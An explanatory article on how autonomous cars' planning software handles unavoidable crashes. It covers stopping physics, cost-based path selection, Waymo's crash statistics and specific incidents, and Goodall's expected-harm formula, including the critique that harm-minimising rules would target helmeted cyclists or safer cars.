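# Unavoidable fatal crashes and autonomous cars: how the software decides whom to protect

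## What makes a crash unavoidable, and how a car's software chooses a path

An autonomous car does all the driving itself within set conditions, and nobody inside has to take over in an emergency. Such cars already carry passengers on ordinary streets. The American robotaxi company Waymo reports more than 200 million miles of real-world driving. Makers promote the technology mainly on safety, because a computer does not drink, get tired or look at a phone. Some crashes will still happen, and in some of them the software will have time to choose between paths that endanger different people, using a rule set long before the crash.

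Engineers, philosophers and lawmakers disagree about whom a car's software should protect in an unavoidable crash, meaning one that no steering or braking available to the car at that moment could prevent. Some would minimize the expected number of deaths. Others would put the people in the car first, forbid weighing one person against another, or have the car brake in its lane whatever happens.

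### Stopping distance and the inevitable collision state

Roboticists call the car's situation at this point an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined this as a state from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle, whatever path it follows. A state includes speed as well as position, and the obstacles may be moving. The textbook passage *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall, which it can no longer avoid hitting. At low speeds there are few such states apart from actual contact, but their number grows steeply with speed.

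Ordinary city driving also produces unavoidable crashes. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), its brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, and they then slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The car covers 2.78 m during the delay and another 12.06 m while braking (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration), so it needs about 14.8 m to stop.

If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the car has only 7.22 m left for braking after the delay and hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. Better sensors and faster computers would help by shortening the delay, but even with no delay the car would need 12 m to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. Better software cannot remove the limits that momentum and tyre grip place on braking.

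Both assumptions are realistic. Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, gives a braking distance of 150 feet from 60 mph, which is a deceleration of 7.9 m/s². *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a delay of 277 milliseconds from sensor to action in a student-built driverless racing car. In the driving model *SWIFT* (2026), the fast part of the computation took about 110 milliseconds.

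A human driver does much worse on the same street. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) divides a driver's reaction into detection, identification, decision and response, and the car keeps its speed through all four. Visual Expert gives about 1.5 seconds as the normal reaction time when a pedestrian enters the lane, and at 50 km/h the car travels almost 21 m in that time. Researchers dispute this figure, and some estimates for urgent situations are between 1.0 and 1.3 seconds. The car covers the 10 m to the pedestrian in 0.72 seconds, so with any of these reaction times it hits the pedestrian at full speed. Even with the 0.6 to 0.7 seconds that *(hu)Man vs. Machine* cites as typical for drivers, the impact speed would be 46 to 49 km/h.

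The car can also steer around an obstacle, but on a city street this often takes no less distance than braking. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuver* (2021) describes a simulator experiment in which the driver's first turn of the wheel set off an automatic swerve around an obstacle. The swerve lasted 1.13 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h covers 15.7 m in that time, more than the 12 m it needs for braking. At 100 km/h the swerve takes less distance than braking, 31 m compared with 48 m. A partial swerve takes less time and may be enough to change whom the car hits. The choice between people therefore arises in situations where the car can no longer stop but can still change course, and the range of these situations is wider at higher speeds.

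Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on whether one considers how the car was driven before the danger appeared. At 40 km/h the same car would stop just in time for the pedestrian at 10 m. The issue arose on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says she came out between two stopped vehicles while the car was travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact at under 6 mph and estimates, from the company's own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

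That comparison begins when the girl appears, but *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution before then, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, so the lower limit did not apply. On Waymo's figures, a car braking equally hard from the same spot at 15 mph would have stopped just short of her (braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, and 15² is less than 17² minus 6²). A car's speed in the seconds before an emergency therefore affects how often its software has to choose between victims.

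A car on real roads cannot be guaranteed to stay out of inevitable collision states, as Fraichard, of the French research institute Inria, explains. With an accurate model of the future, his group could design motion guaranteed to avoid every collision, but nobody has such a model. There are two substitutes. The more cautious one treats every place that a road user could reach as occupied. Someone able to run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 6 m after two seconds, and after a few more seconds the areas that road users could reach cover the street and leave no safe path. The other assigns probabilities to those places, which lets the car reduce the risk of collision but not rule it out. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, by Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, describes the same difficulty with robots moving among people. A robot that avoids every possible inevitable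 collision state has to stop and wait far too often, so the paper's robot accepts a certain probability of collision instead.

Fraichard proposes a weaker guarantee, which a car can meet, that it will be standing still if a collision happens. If everything on the road met this guarantee, there would be no collisions. But drivers do not always stop in time, so a stationary car can still be hit. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) describes an automated car waiting at a traffic light, hemmed in by other vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete information about its surroundings and an almost instant reaction, the car cannot avoid the crash.

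### From sensors to brakes

Driving software traditionally works in four stages: perception, prediction, path planning and control. (Some newer systems replace much of this sequence with a single learned model.)

Perception turns sensor signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Each sensor compensates for weaknesses in the others. Radar, for instance, works in fog and snow. Prediction then estimates where each object may go. Waymo says its system predicts many possible paths for other road users. This matters because a pedestrian at the kerb may wait, walk or run, and a plan that suits one of these cases may be fatal in another.

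The path planner takes over from there, and most of the moral interest lies in this part. *RACP* (2024) sets out a common method. The planner first generates a set of candidate paths by combining changes of speed (hold it, accelerate, yield) with sideways movements (keep the lane, change lane, edge over a little). It then discards the candidates that break fixed constraints. Each path that survives receives a cost from a formula that the developers have written, and the planner selects the cheapest:

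τ* = arg min J(τ)

In this notation, τ is a candidate path, J(τ) is its cost, and τ* is the path with the lowest cost. The decision function is the formula or procedure that produces the scores. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes an open-source planner, FrenetiX, that works the same way. It repeatedly plans short stretches of path, discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Typical costs include risk and abrupt movement.

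The last stage, control, converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure and corrects for deviations as the car moves. Waymo adds independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond.

Under ordinary conditions, the planner discards any path that ends in a collision. In an inevitable collision state every path ends in one, so a strict filter would leave no path to choose. The developers must therefore supply either a fixed fallback, such as full braking, or a way to score collisions against each other. Either one is a crash-choice rule, the part of the decision function that determines which people bear the risk when a crash is unavoidable.

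The software has time to apply such a rule, but not much. Even with braking, the 50 km/h car reaches the pedestrian about 0.84 seconds after they step out, which is enough time for about seven rounds of computation at 110 milliseconds each. Slow software quickly uses up this time. In the *SWIFT* tests, a driving model ran 220 simulated routes with artificial delays between observation and action. Its driving score was about 76 with a delay of 100 milliseconds and 50 with a delay of half a second. With a full second's delay, the score fell to 11 and the model successfully completed fewer than one route in a hundred.

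In those rounds, the computer can use the car's speed and a fair estimate of the distance to each object to calculate how fast the car would be going at impact on each path, and roughly at what angle. A human driver could not do this in the time. Injuries are harder to predict, because whether a person survives a blow at 32 km/h depends on age, health, how the body lands and what the head strikes, and sensors measure little of this. Other people's behaviour is also uncertain. The pedestrian may jump back or freeze, and the cyclist in the next lane may brake or swerve. Goodall stresses that outcomes are predictions, so the software has to estimate the possible results of each path, how likely they are, and how reliable those estimates are given the quality of the sensor data. The simplest way to combine severity and probability is expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's severity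 multiplied by its probability, and Goodall gives a formula of this type.

Designers have to choose whose harm the software counts, because physics does not determine it. In its account of planning, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle under limited knowledge of its surroundings. A planner that used only this definition would give no direct weight to the harm a pedestrian might suffer, and hitting a pedestrian poses little danger to the car. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users. Similar choices occur in ordinary driving, though they are easier to see in an unavoidable crash, where someone gets hurt. When a car passes a cyclist with oncoming traffic on the other side, giving one more room leaves less for the other, and a cost formula that someone wrote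 determines the split. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), from the Technical University of Munich, notes that path planning strongly affects, at least implicitly, how risk is distributed among road users.

### A rule written in advance

A driver who swerves to miss a child and hits a cyclist has had only a second or two to react, and most of that time passes before the driver's hands move. Few people would call this a full decision, and they would judge it leniently unless the driver had been speeding or drunk. Software developers whose rule sends cars towards cyclists cannot claim the same leniency, because they did not write the rule in a panic. As Goodall puts it, the car's response comes from logic that programmers developed and coded months or years earlier. They had time to think, colleagues to consult and data to study.

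A software rule also differs from a driver's reflex in scale, because it operates in every car that runs the software. NHTSA estimated that 3,067 vehicles used the same generation of Waymo's driving system as the car in Santa Monica. If a rule shifts a small risk from passengers to pedestrians, it does so across a whole fleet. That makes it more like a regulation than an individual act, so it is reasonable to ask who approved it and whether the people at risk had any say.

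The programmed rule also has advantages. The people who write it do not know who will be in the crash, so they cannot favour themselves or a friend, as a frightened driver might well do. Others can also inspect and criticise a written rule before anyone is hurt. Both advantages depend on the company disclosing the rule, or on a regulator demanding it.

Some engineers would rather not program cars to choose between crashes, and would have the car hand control to a person or just brake. The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, notes that people often react too slowly to take over, and compares leaving crashes out of the programming to leaving lifeboats off the Titanic because the ship was thought unsinkable. Full braking in lane is harder to dismiss, because it is simple and predictable and other road users can allow for it. But it is still a rule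 for choosing between crashes, and it puts the risk on the person straight ahead.

Much of the debate borrows from the trolley problem. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In another version, you can save the five only by pushing somebody in front of the trolley. Many people who would divert the trolley would refuse to push, even though the numbers are the same, and the trolley problem proper is to explain why. In one car version, five passengers will die against an obstacle unless their car mounts the pavement and kills one pedestrian. In another, the car has one passenger and there are five pedestrians on the pavement. Nyholm doubts that this literature can give programmers much guidance. Trolley cases include only a few morally relevant facts and set aside legal and moral responsibility,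 which is central to real traffic. They also assume that outcomes are certain, while a car has only probabilities. That last objection seems the most serious, since a rule for certain deaths may not settle how to compare a 4% risk to one person with a 2% risk to another. Goodall shares the worry but still finds such thought experiments useful for testing a proposed rule against awkward cases.

The two trolley cases reflect an old disagreement about what makes an action right. Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of this view, seeks as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, so one fewer death counts heavily, whoever dies and however it happens. Deontologists ask instead whether the action respects our duties. In Immanuel Kant's version, people must act on principles fit to be universal laws and must never treat anyone merely as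 a means. On such a view, steering at a bystander can be wrong even if fewer people die as a result. Goodall observes that engineers may find either approach appealing, because computers are good at both maximising functions and following rules. But neither approach translates easily into code. Adding up outcomes requires someone to put deaths, injuries and damage on one scale. Rules have gaps, and a machine applies them literally. Goodall points out that a car with a strict duty to let no human come to harm could not brake hard to avoid a collision, because its passengers might suffer whiplash.

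### The three-path example

An invented crash allows a direct comparison of the competing rules. An autonomous car carries one occupant. A pedestrian has stepped into its lane, too close for the car to stop, though it can still steer. A cyclist is riding in the next lane to the left, and there is a wall on the right. The planner has three paths left:

| Path | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Total |
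|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B: brake and steer left | 5 | 25 | 1 | 31 |
| C: brake and steer right into the wall | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

The table gives made-up figures for deaths per 1,000 such crashes. A value of 40 means that the pedestrian has a 4% chance of dying if the car takes path A. The table leaves out nonfatal injuries, which would be far more common in real crashes and could change the comparison.

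The three people are also connected to the danger in different ways, which the numbers do not show. The pedestrian helped create it by stepping out, perhaps carelessly, perhaps because a parked van blocked the view. The occupant chose to travel by car and has a seat belt and an airbag. The cyclist is an uninvolved person, someone who had no part in creating the danger, and is at risk only if the car turns left. The rules differ on whether any of this should count.

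Real software would have no such table. The totals for B and C differ by three deaths in 1,000 crashes, and a car probably could not estimate risks that precisely in under a second, when the pedestrian might still jump back. The table uses fixed figures to set that difficulty aside, so any disagreement between two rules comes from the rules themselves.

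## The robotaxi crash record: why some deaths remain

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for their crash record to show how often they hurt people and which kinds of crash remain. Most of the usable evidence concerns Waymo. American operators have to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

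Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver through the end of June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 93% less common, and crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common.

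### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash rate in this comparison is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where the cars operate, and keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They then divide the number of crashed vehicles, not the number of crashes, by the miles driven. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as either driver, but it would look twice as bad if it were compared with the one-in-200 figure.

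The researchers adjust the human benchmark in two ways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so they give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. Police also never hear about many human crashes, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries, so the researchers raise the benchmark for injury crashes. Without this second adjustment, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark for serious injuries isn't corrected for unreported crashes, which may make human drivers look safer than they are.

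Waymo counts every injury crash that involves contact with one of its cars, whoever caused it, unless the car was legally parked. The injured person can be anyone in the chain of collisions, inside the robotaxi or not. For example, if a speeding driver hits a waiting Waymo and breaks a leg, the crash is included in Waymo's count.

The benchmark is the average driver in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but no one knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The company did the analysis itself, though the methods have passed peer review and anyone can download the data. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics want more independent evaluations and point out that severe crashes are so rare that the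 counts remain small.

IIHS carried out one such evaluation, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. The researchers read the description of each incident and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

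This agreement between two different methods is good evidence that the reduction is real, though the evidence is not fully independent because the mileage and crash descriptions still came from the companies. The result also varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said that the present system of data collection could not keep track of a large expansion.

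None of these benchmark figures applies to freeways. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every city. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of safety in a construction zone at 65 mph, where the hazards and stopping distances are different.

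The data also provide little evidence about deaths. Waymo counts them under "serious injury or worse" and does not report them separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, puts American road deaths at about 115 a day. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so this comes to roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, three or four deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, but a fleet no safer than average would have a one-in-eight chance of having one or none. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a loose guide to city driving. The 95% reduction is therefore strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but it does not establish that deaths have fallen by the same proportion.

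### The crashes that fall least

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. The table shows how many injury crashes Waymo's cars had over 271.3 million miles and how many Waymo expects human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
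| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes and almost half of Waymo's. Front-to-rear and secondary crashes together account for about 60% of Waymo's injury crashes.

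A car has much more control over what it hits with its front end than over what hits it from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Software that keeps its distance and never looks away from the road prevents nearly all crashes of the first kind. It can also brake earlier and more smoothly to give the driver behind more time, but avoiding a rear-end crash then depends on that driver. Because Waymo's cars are rear-ended less often than human drivers, the data suggest that robotaxis don't commonly invite such crashes by stopping abruptly, as people sometimes suspect, though this may happen in particular cases.

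At intersections, by contrast, many crashes happen because someone runs a red light or misjudges a gap. A robotaxi seldom makes these mistakes, and it can spot another driver making them and slow down in time. Slotkin, who sees the results in hospital, describes intersection crashes as among the deadliest that trauma teams treat.

Waymo found a similar pattern when its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the Waymo system in place of one of the people involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the initiator, the road user whose action set off the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the responder, who had to react to someone else's action.

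The first result is impressive but not very surprising, since the software does not cause crashes by speeding or driving drunk. The second is more relevant to unavoidable crashes. The system still collided in 18% of the responder cases, despite its fast reactions and view in all directions. Some of these collisions might no longer have been fatal, because braking early softens the impact even when the car cannot stop in time. The company was simulating its own product, based on one Arizona city, and the other road users in the simulation could not react as real people would. Still, like the street data, the results suggest that other road users start most of the remaining crashes.

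### What the cars could have done

The details of a fatal crash involving a robotaxi in Dallas in August 2026 suggest that the crash did not involve a choice between people. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) places it on Maple Avenue, late on a Friday night. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, an empty Waymo was travelling at about 24 mph when its sensors detected a man some 150 feet ahead, entering the road on the far side. The car began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone then hit him from behind and threw him about 30 feet, into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph by then, and he struck its left rear side. He died in hospital, and police said that nobody was at fault.

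At 35 mph a body covers 30 feet in about 0.6 seconds. A car moving at 5 mph can stop in less time than that, but under the braking assumptions used earlier, stopping would shorten its travel by only about half a metre. The robotaxi had no occupant to protect, and the reports mention nobody else it could have hit instead. It could slightly change where it was when the man landed, but it did not have to choose between people. The SUV driver's choice of speed mattered most. The robotaxi's braking as soon as the man stepped into the road also mattered, because he hit a car moving at 5 mph instead of 24.

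In a similar crash in San Francisco in 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi from another company, Cruise. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian along the road, probably making the injuries worse. According to Alvarez, Brad Templeton, a veteran of the autonomous car industry, thinks that Cruise was not to blame for the first collision but that its handling of the aftermath, including what it told regulators, contributed to the company's closure. The software's harmful decision was to move the car after the impact instead of keeping it still, and recognizing that mistake doesn't require a theory of how to rank victims.

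In the Santa Monica crash of January 2026, the nine-year-old came out from behind a tall SUV, according to Waymo. The NTSB's preliminary account puts the crash at about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather on a dry road. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school, so it was empty too. At 17 mph, a full swerve would take 8.6 m, based on the 1.13-second average from the simulator study cited earlier, while stopping takes about 5 m. Braking was the better option for everyone at that speed, and a swerve might have endangered people in the vehicles around her. There was a trade-off between a quicker journey and the children's safety a few seconds earlier, when the car set its speed along a street beside a school.

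Both cars were empty, which is common. Using state figures, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger. Some dilemmas disappear when the car is empty. In the three-path example, path C, into the wall, puts only the occupant at risk. With nobody inside, it would damage the car but kill no one, so any rule that compares the danger to people would choose it. Only a rule that the car must always brake in its lane would still send it towards the pedestrian.

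Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA contain several cases in which the car could do almost nothing. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026, a fast-moving SUV hit the rear right side of a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The SUV driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The crash is almost identical to the case Goodall imagined in 2014, involving a car and a distracted truck driver. In Atlanta in October, a speeding car hit an SUV at an intersection, bounced off a wall and ran into a Waymo that had just stopped in its lane, according to The Machine Record.

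A third report comes closer to a choice about whom to protect. At night in Los Angeles in September, an SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and drove on the wrong side of the road towards a Waymo robotaxi. According to Waymo's description in The Machine Record, the robotaxi began to slow, and the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight on the kerb. The SUV driver was seriously injured. With slightly more warning, a different planner might have steered out of the way, and then it would have mattered who was in the next lane or on the pavement. Waymo's description mentions nobody in either place. Braking did not confine the danger to the lane either, since somebody could have been standing by the streetlight.

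Milder conflicts between people's safety come up in everyday driving. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). When another vehicle is close behind, braking harder for a pedestrian protects the pedestrian but increases the risk to the car's own passengers and the people following. Traffic law settles most such cases by making the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. A path planner also has to choose how hard to brake, and that choice trades one risk against the other.

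### Whether the choice ever arises

David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the car version of the trolley problem a myth. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article in the French car magazine Caradisiac, reports his argument that an autonomous car could not, in theory, end up in a situation where it cannot prevent the accident, and comments "Vraiment ?" (really?).

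Taken literally, the argument is wrong. The Waymo in Scottsdale was standing at a red light, and careful driving could not have stopped the SUV behind it. A car also can't be sure of stopping for every possible danger unless it crawls past each parked van, as the example of the 10-metre pedestrian showed. A weaker claim fits the record much better, namely that unavoidable crashes happen but hardly ever give the car a choice of victim. None of the crashes above clearly required the car to harm one person to spare another.

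The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gave a more careful version of the objection in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018). He argued that the assumptions behind trolley cases are in tension with each other. The car must have too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose which collision to have. His argument can be extended to perception, since a car that sees well enough to tell its potential victims apart will usually have seen them early enough to slow down. Himmelreich would rather focus on ordinary situations that every car meets all the time, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view.

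The tension is real but not a contradiction, because a fast car needs less distance to swerve than to stop. If an obstacle appears 40 m ahead of a car at 100 km/h, the car cannot stop in time but can still swerve around it, so it matters who is in the next lane. At city speeds, a car needs less distance to stop than to swerve fully, so it has a choice only when a partial swerve would be enough. Himmelreich's objection is therefore strongest on city streets, where Waymo's cars have driven nearly all their miles, and weaker on freeways, where there is little driverless experience to check it against.

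A large fleet also encounters rare events repeatedly. Waymo now adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If a real choice between people came up once in 100 million miles, a human driver would almost certainly never face one, but Waymo's cars would face about two a year. Ordinary crashes already increase with fleet size. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell. Waymo states that pedestrians suddenly appearing from behind parked cars and other vehicles running red lights, situations that could lead to such a choice, "happen regularly" at its scale.

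It is unknown how often these situations leave the car a choice, and the public record cannot settle the question. Crash reports describe what the car did, but not the other paths its planner scored and rejected. If a car turns away from one person and narrowly misses another, there may be no crash report.

Even if no Waymo had faced such a choice in its 271.3 million miles, a standard rule of thumb says the true rate could still be as high as three in that distance, at 95% confidence. If autonomous cars drove all of America's 3.2 trillion miles a year at that rate, they would face about 35,000 such choices annually. The actual number may be far smaller. Many of the crashes above began with a speeding or wrong-way human driver, and few of those would remain if software drove every car, though pedestrians would still step out from behind vans.

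These figures also allow a rough estimate of what a crash-choice rule could achieve. If all 35,000 cases were like the three-path example, an assumption that favors those who think the rule important, path A would lead to 40 deaths per 1,000 crashes and path C to 28. The choice between them would change the yearly total by about 420 deaths, around 1% of the number who now die on American roads. Given such a small difference, Slotkin's worry that excessive demands on the technology will delay it and lead to more deaths is quite persuasive. The rule would have a much larger effect on who dies. About 1,400 pedestrians and no occupants would die in these crashes each year if every car took path A, compared with about 1,000 occupants and no pedestrians if every car took path C.

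## Minimising total harm: Goodall's formula and the helmeted cyclist

Under the simplest crash-choice rule, the car adds up the harm each path is likely to cause and takes the path with the smallest total, whoever the victims are. Noah Goodall put this rule into a formula in his 2014 paper on crashing. He also showed that the rule would sometimes steer a car at people because they had protected themselves.

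### The formula and the bus on the bridge

For each path open to the car, the formula gives a score:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X), for every outcome x in X

Here X is the set of things that could happen if the car takes that path, and x is one of them, such as the pedestrian breaking a leg. P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome given the path. s(x) is the outcome's severity as a number, which is higher for a death than for a broken leg, and higher for a broken leg than for a dented door. Σ means "add up", and the result, f(X), is the path's expected harm.

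Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and severity the hardest part morally. Engineers can test a probability against crash records. If the software predicts a 4% risk of death at some impact speed, they can eventually check whether about 4% of people died at that speed. But somebody has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death, or whether it is worse to die at 20 than at 70, because crash records can't answer those questions.

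*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) reproduces a table of risks from a Google patent, for a car that is stuck behind a truck and could change lanes to see the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, while losing the information from a camera's current position has a severity of 10 and a probability of 10%. Each therefore adds 1 to the total risk of changing lanes. The figures are only examples, but a car that plans this way needs severities and probabilities like these.

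In Goodall's main case, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for one vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash for two vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past injures nobody if the bus returns to its lane in time, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. Otherwise the vehicles collide at the corner, which tends to injure people more than a full frontal impact does.

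The paper gives no numbers for this case, so suppose that going off the bridge has a severity of 60, all of it suffered by the people in the car. The head-on crash has a severity of 50, with 30 in the car and 20 in the bus. The corner crash has a severity of 100, but there is a 10% chance that the bus swings back and avoids it. Squeezing past therefore scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The car hits the bus head-on because that option has the lowest score. Squeezing past would be the best choice only if the bus were more likely than not to swing back.

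If the bus carries more people, so that the head-on crash does 40 units of harm there instead of 20, the crash's total harm rises to 70 and the car drives off the bridge. Goodall asks whether it should matter if the bus has one passenger or three, and whether they are children. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a similar case with a school bus on a cliff road. A collision would endanger 30 people, while driving off the cliff would certainly kill the one person in the car. Under the rule, the car drives off the cliff if the average risk of death in the collision is more than one in 30.

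### The helmet

The three-path example counts only deaths, so each death can have a severity of 1. The scores are then the totals already given: 40 for braking in lane (path A), 31 for steering left (path B) and 28 for steering into the wall (path C). The car takes path C because it has the lowest score.

Now give the cyclist a helmet that cuts their risk on path B from 25 to 20.

| Cyclist | Path chosen | Pedestrian | Cyclist's risk | Occupant | Total |
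|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helmet | C: into the wall | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Helmet | B: steer left | 5 | 20 | 1 | 26 |

Steering left now totals 26, two less than hitting the wall, so the car steers at the cyclist. Wearing a helmet has raised the cyclist's risk of death in this crash from 0 to 20 in 1,000. The person who gains most is the occupant, whose risk falls from 28 to 1 in 1,000.

The car's choice changes when the cyclist's risk on path B drops below 22. If a poor helmet cuts the risk to 23, the car still hits the wall. If a slightly better one cuts it to 21, the car takes path B, and the cyclist faces nearly as much danger as they would on that path without a helmet.

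Lin worries that such software would encourage riders to leave their helmets at home, but the incentive would probably be weak. This helmet prevents 5 cyclist deaths per 1,000 crashes in which the car would hit the cyclist anyway, but adds 20 per 1,000 three-path crashes. Wearing it would therefore still make the cyclist safer overall unless such dilemmas were more than a quarter as common as ordinary crashes, and the robotaxi record suggests that they are much rarer. However rare they are, it is unfair that the car turns towards the cyclist only because they followed road safety advice and wore a helmet.

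In Goodall's version, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Under the rule, the car always hits the rider with the helmet. In Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), only 2% of participating readers of the robotics website agreed with that choice. Another 10% would have hit the rider without a helmet, 45% wanted the car just to brake, and 30% said it should not be able to detect helmets at all. Yet 52% of participants said that cars should minimise overall harm to pedestrians and passengers by spreading it out. The poll shows how easily people can accept the general principle and reject what follows from it. Because it surveyed robotics enthusiasts, it is a poor guide to public opinion, though much larger surveys have also found support for saving more lives.

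### Safety ratings, sex and age

By the same arithmetic, software that had to hit one of two cars would choose the one with the better safety rating, because its occupants would be more likely to survive. Goodall objects that this targets people who paid for safety rather than those who did not. Measuring severity in dollars, using insurers' damage estimates, would add another bias, since the software would then choose to hit the cheaper vehicle.

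Small shifts of this kind can happen without an emergency. Goodall describes another patent, in which a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car keeps further from the truck, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, this moves some risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars, who never agreed to it.

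People also differ in how likely they are to survive a crash. Goodall cites Leonard Evans's analysis of fatal crashes in America, which found that a female driver is 28% more likely to die in a crash than a male driver of similar age. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. A car with face recognition could estimate these traits and adjust its probabilities. If it aimed to minimise deaths, it would tend to steer away from women, old people and drunk people, and towards sober young men.

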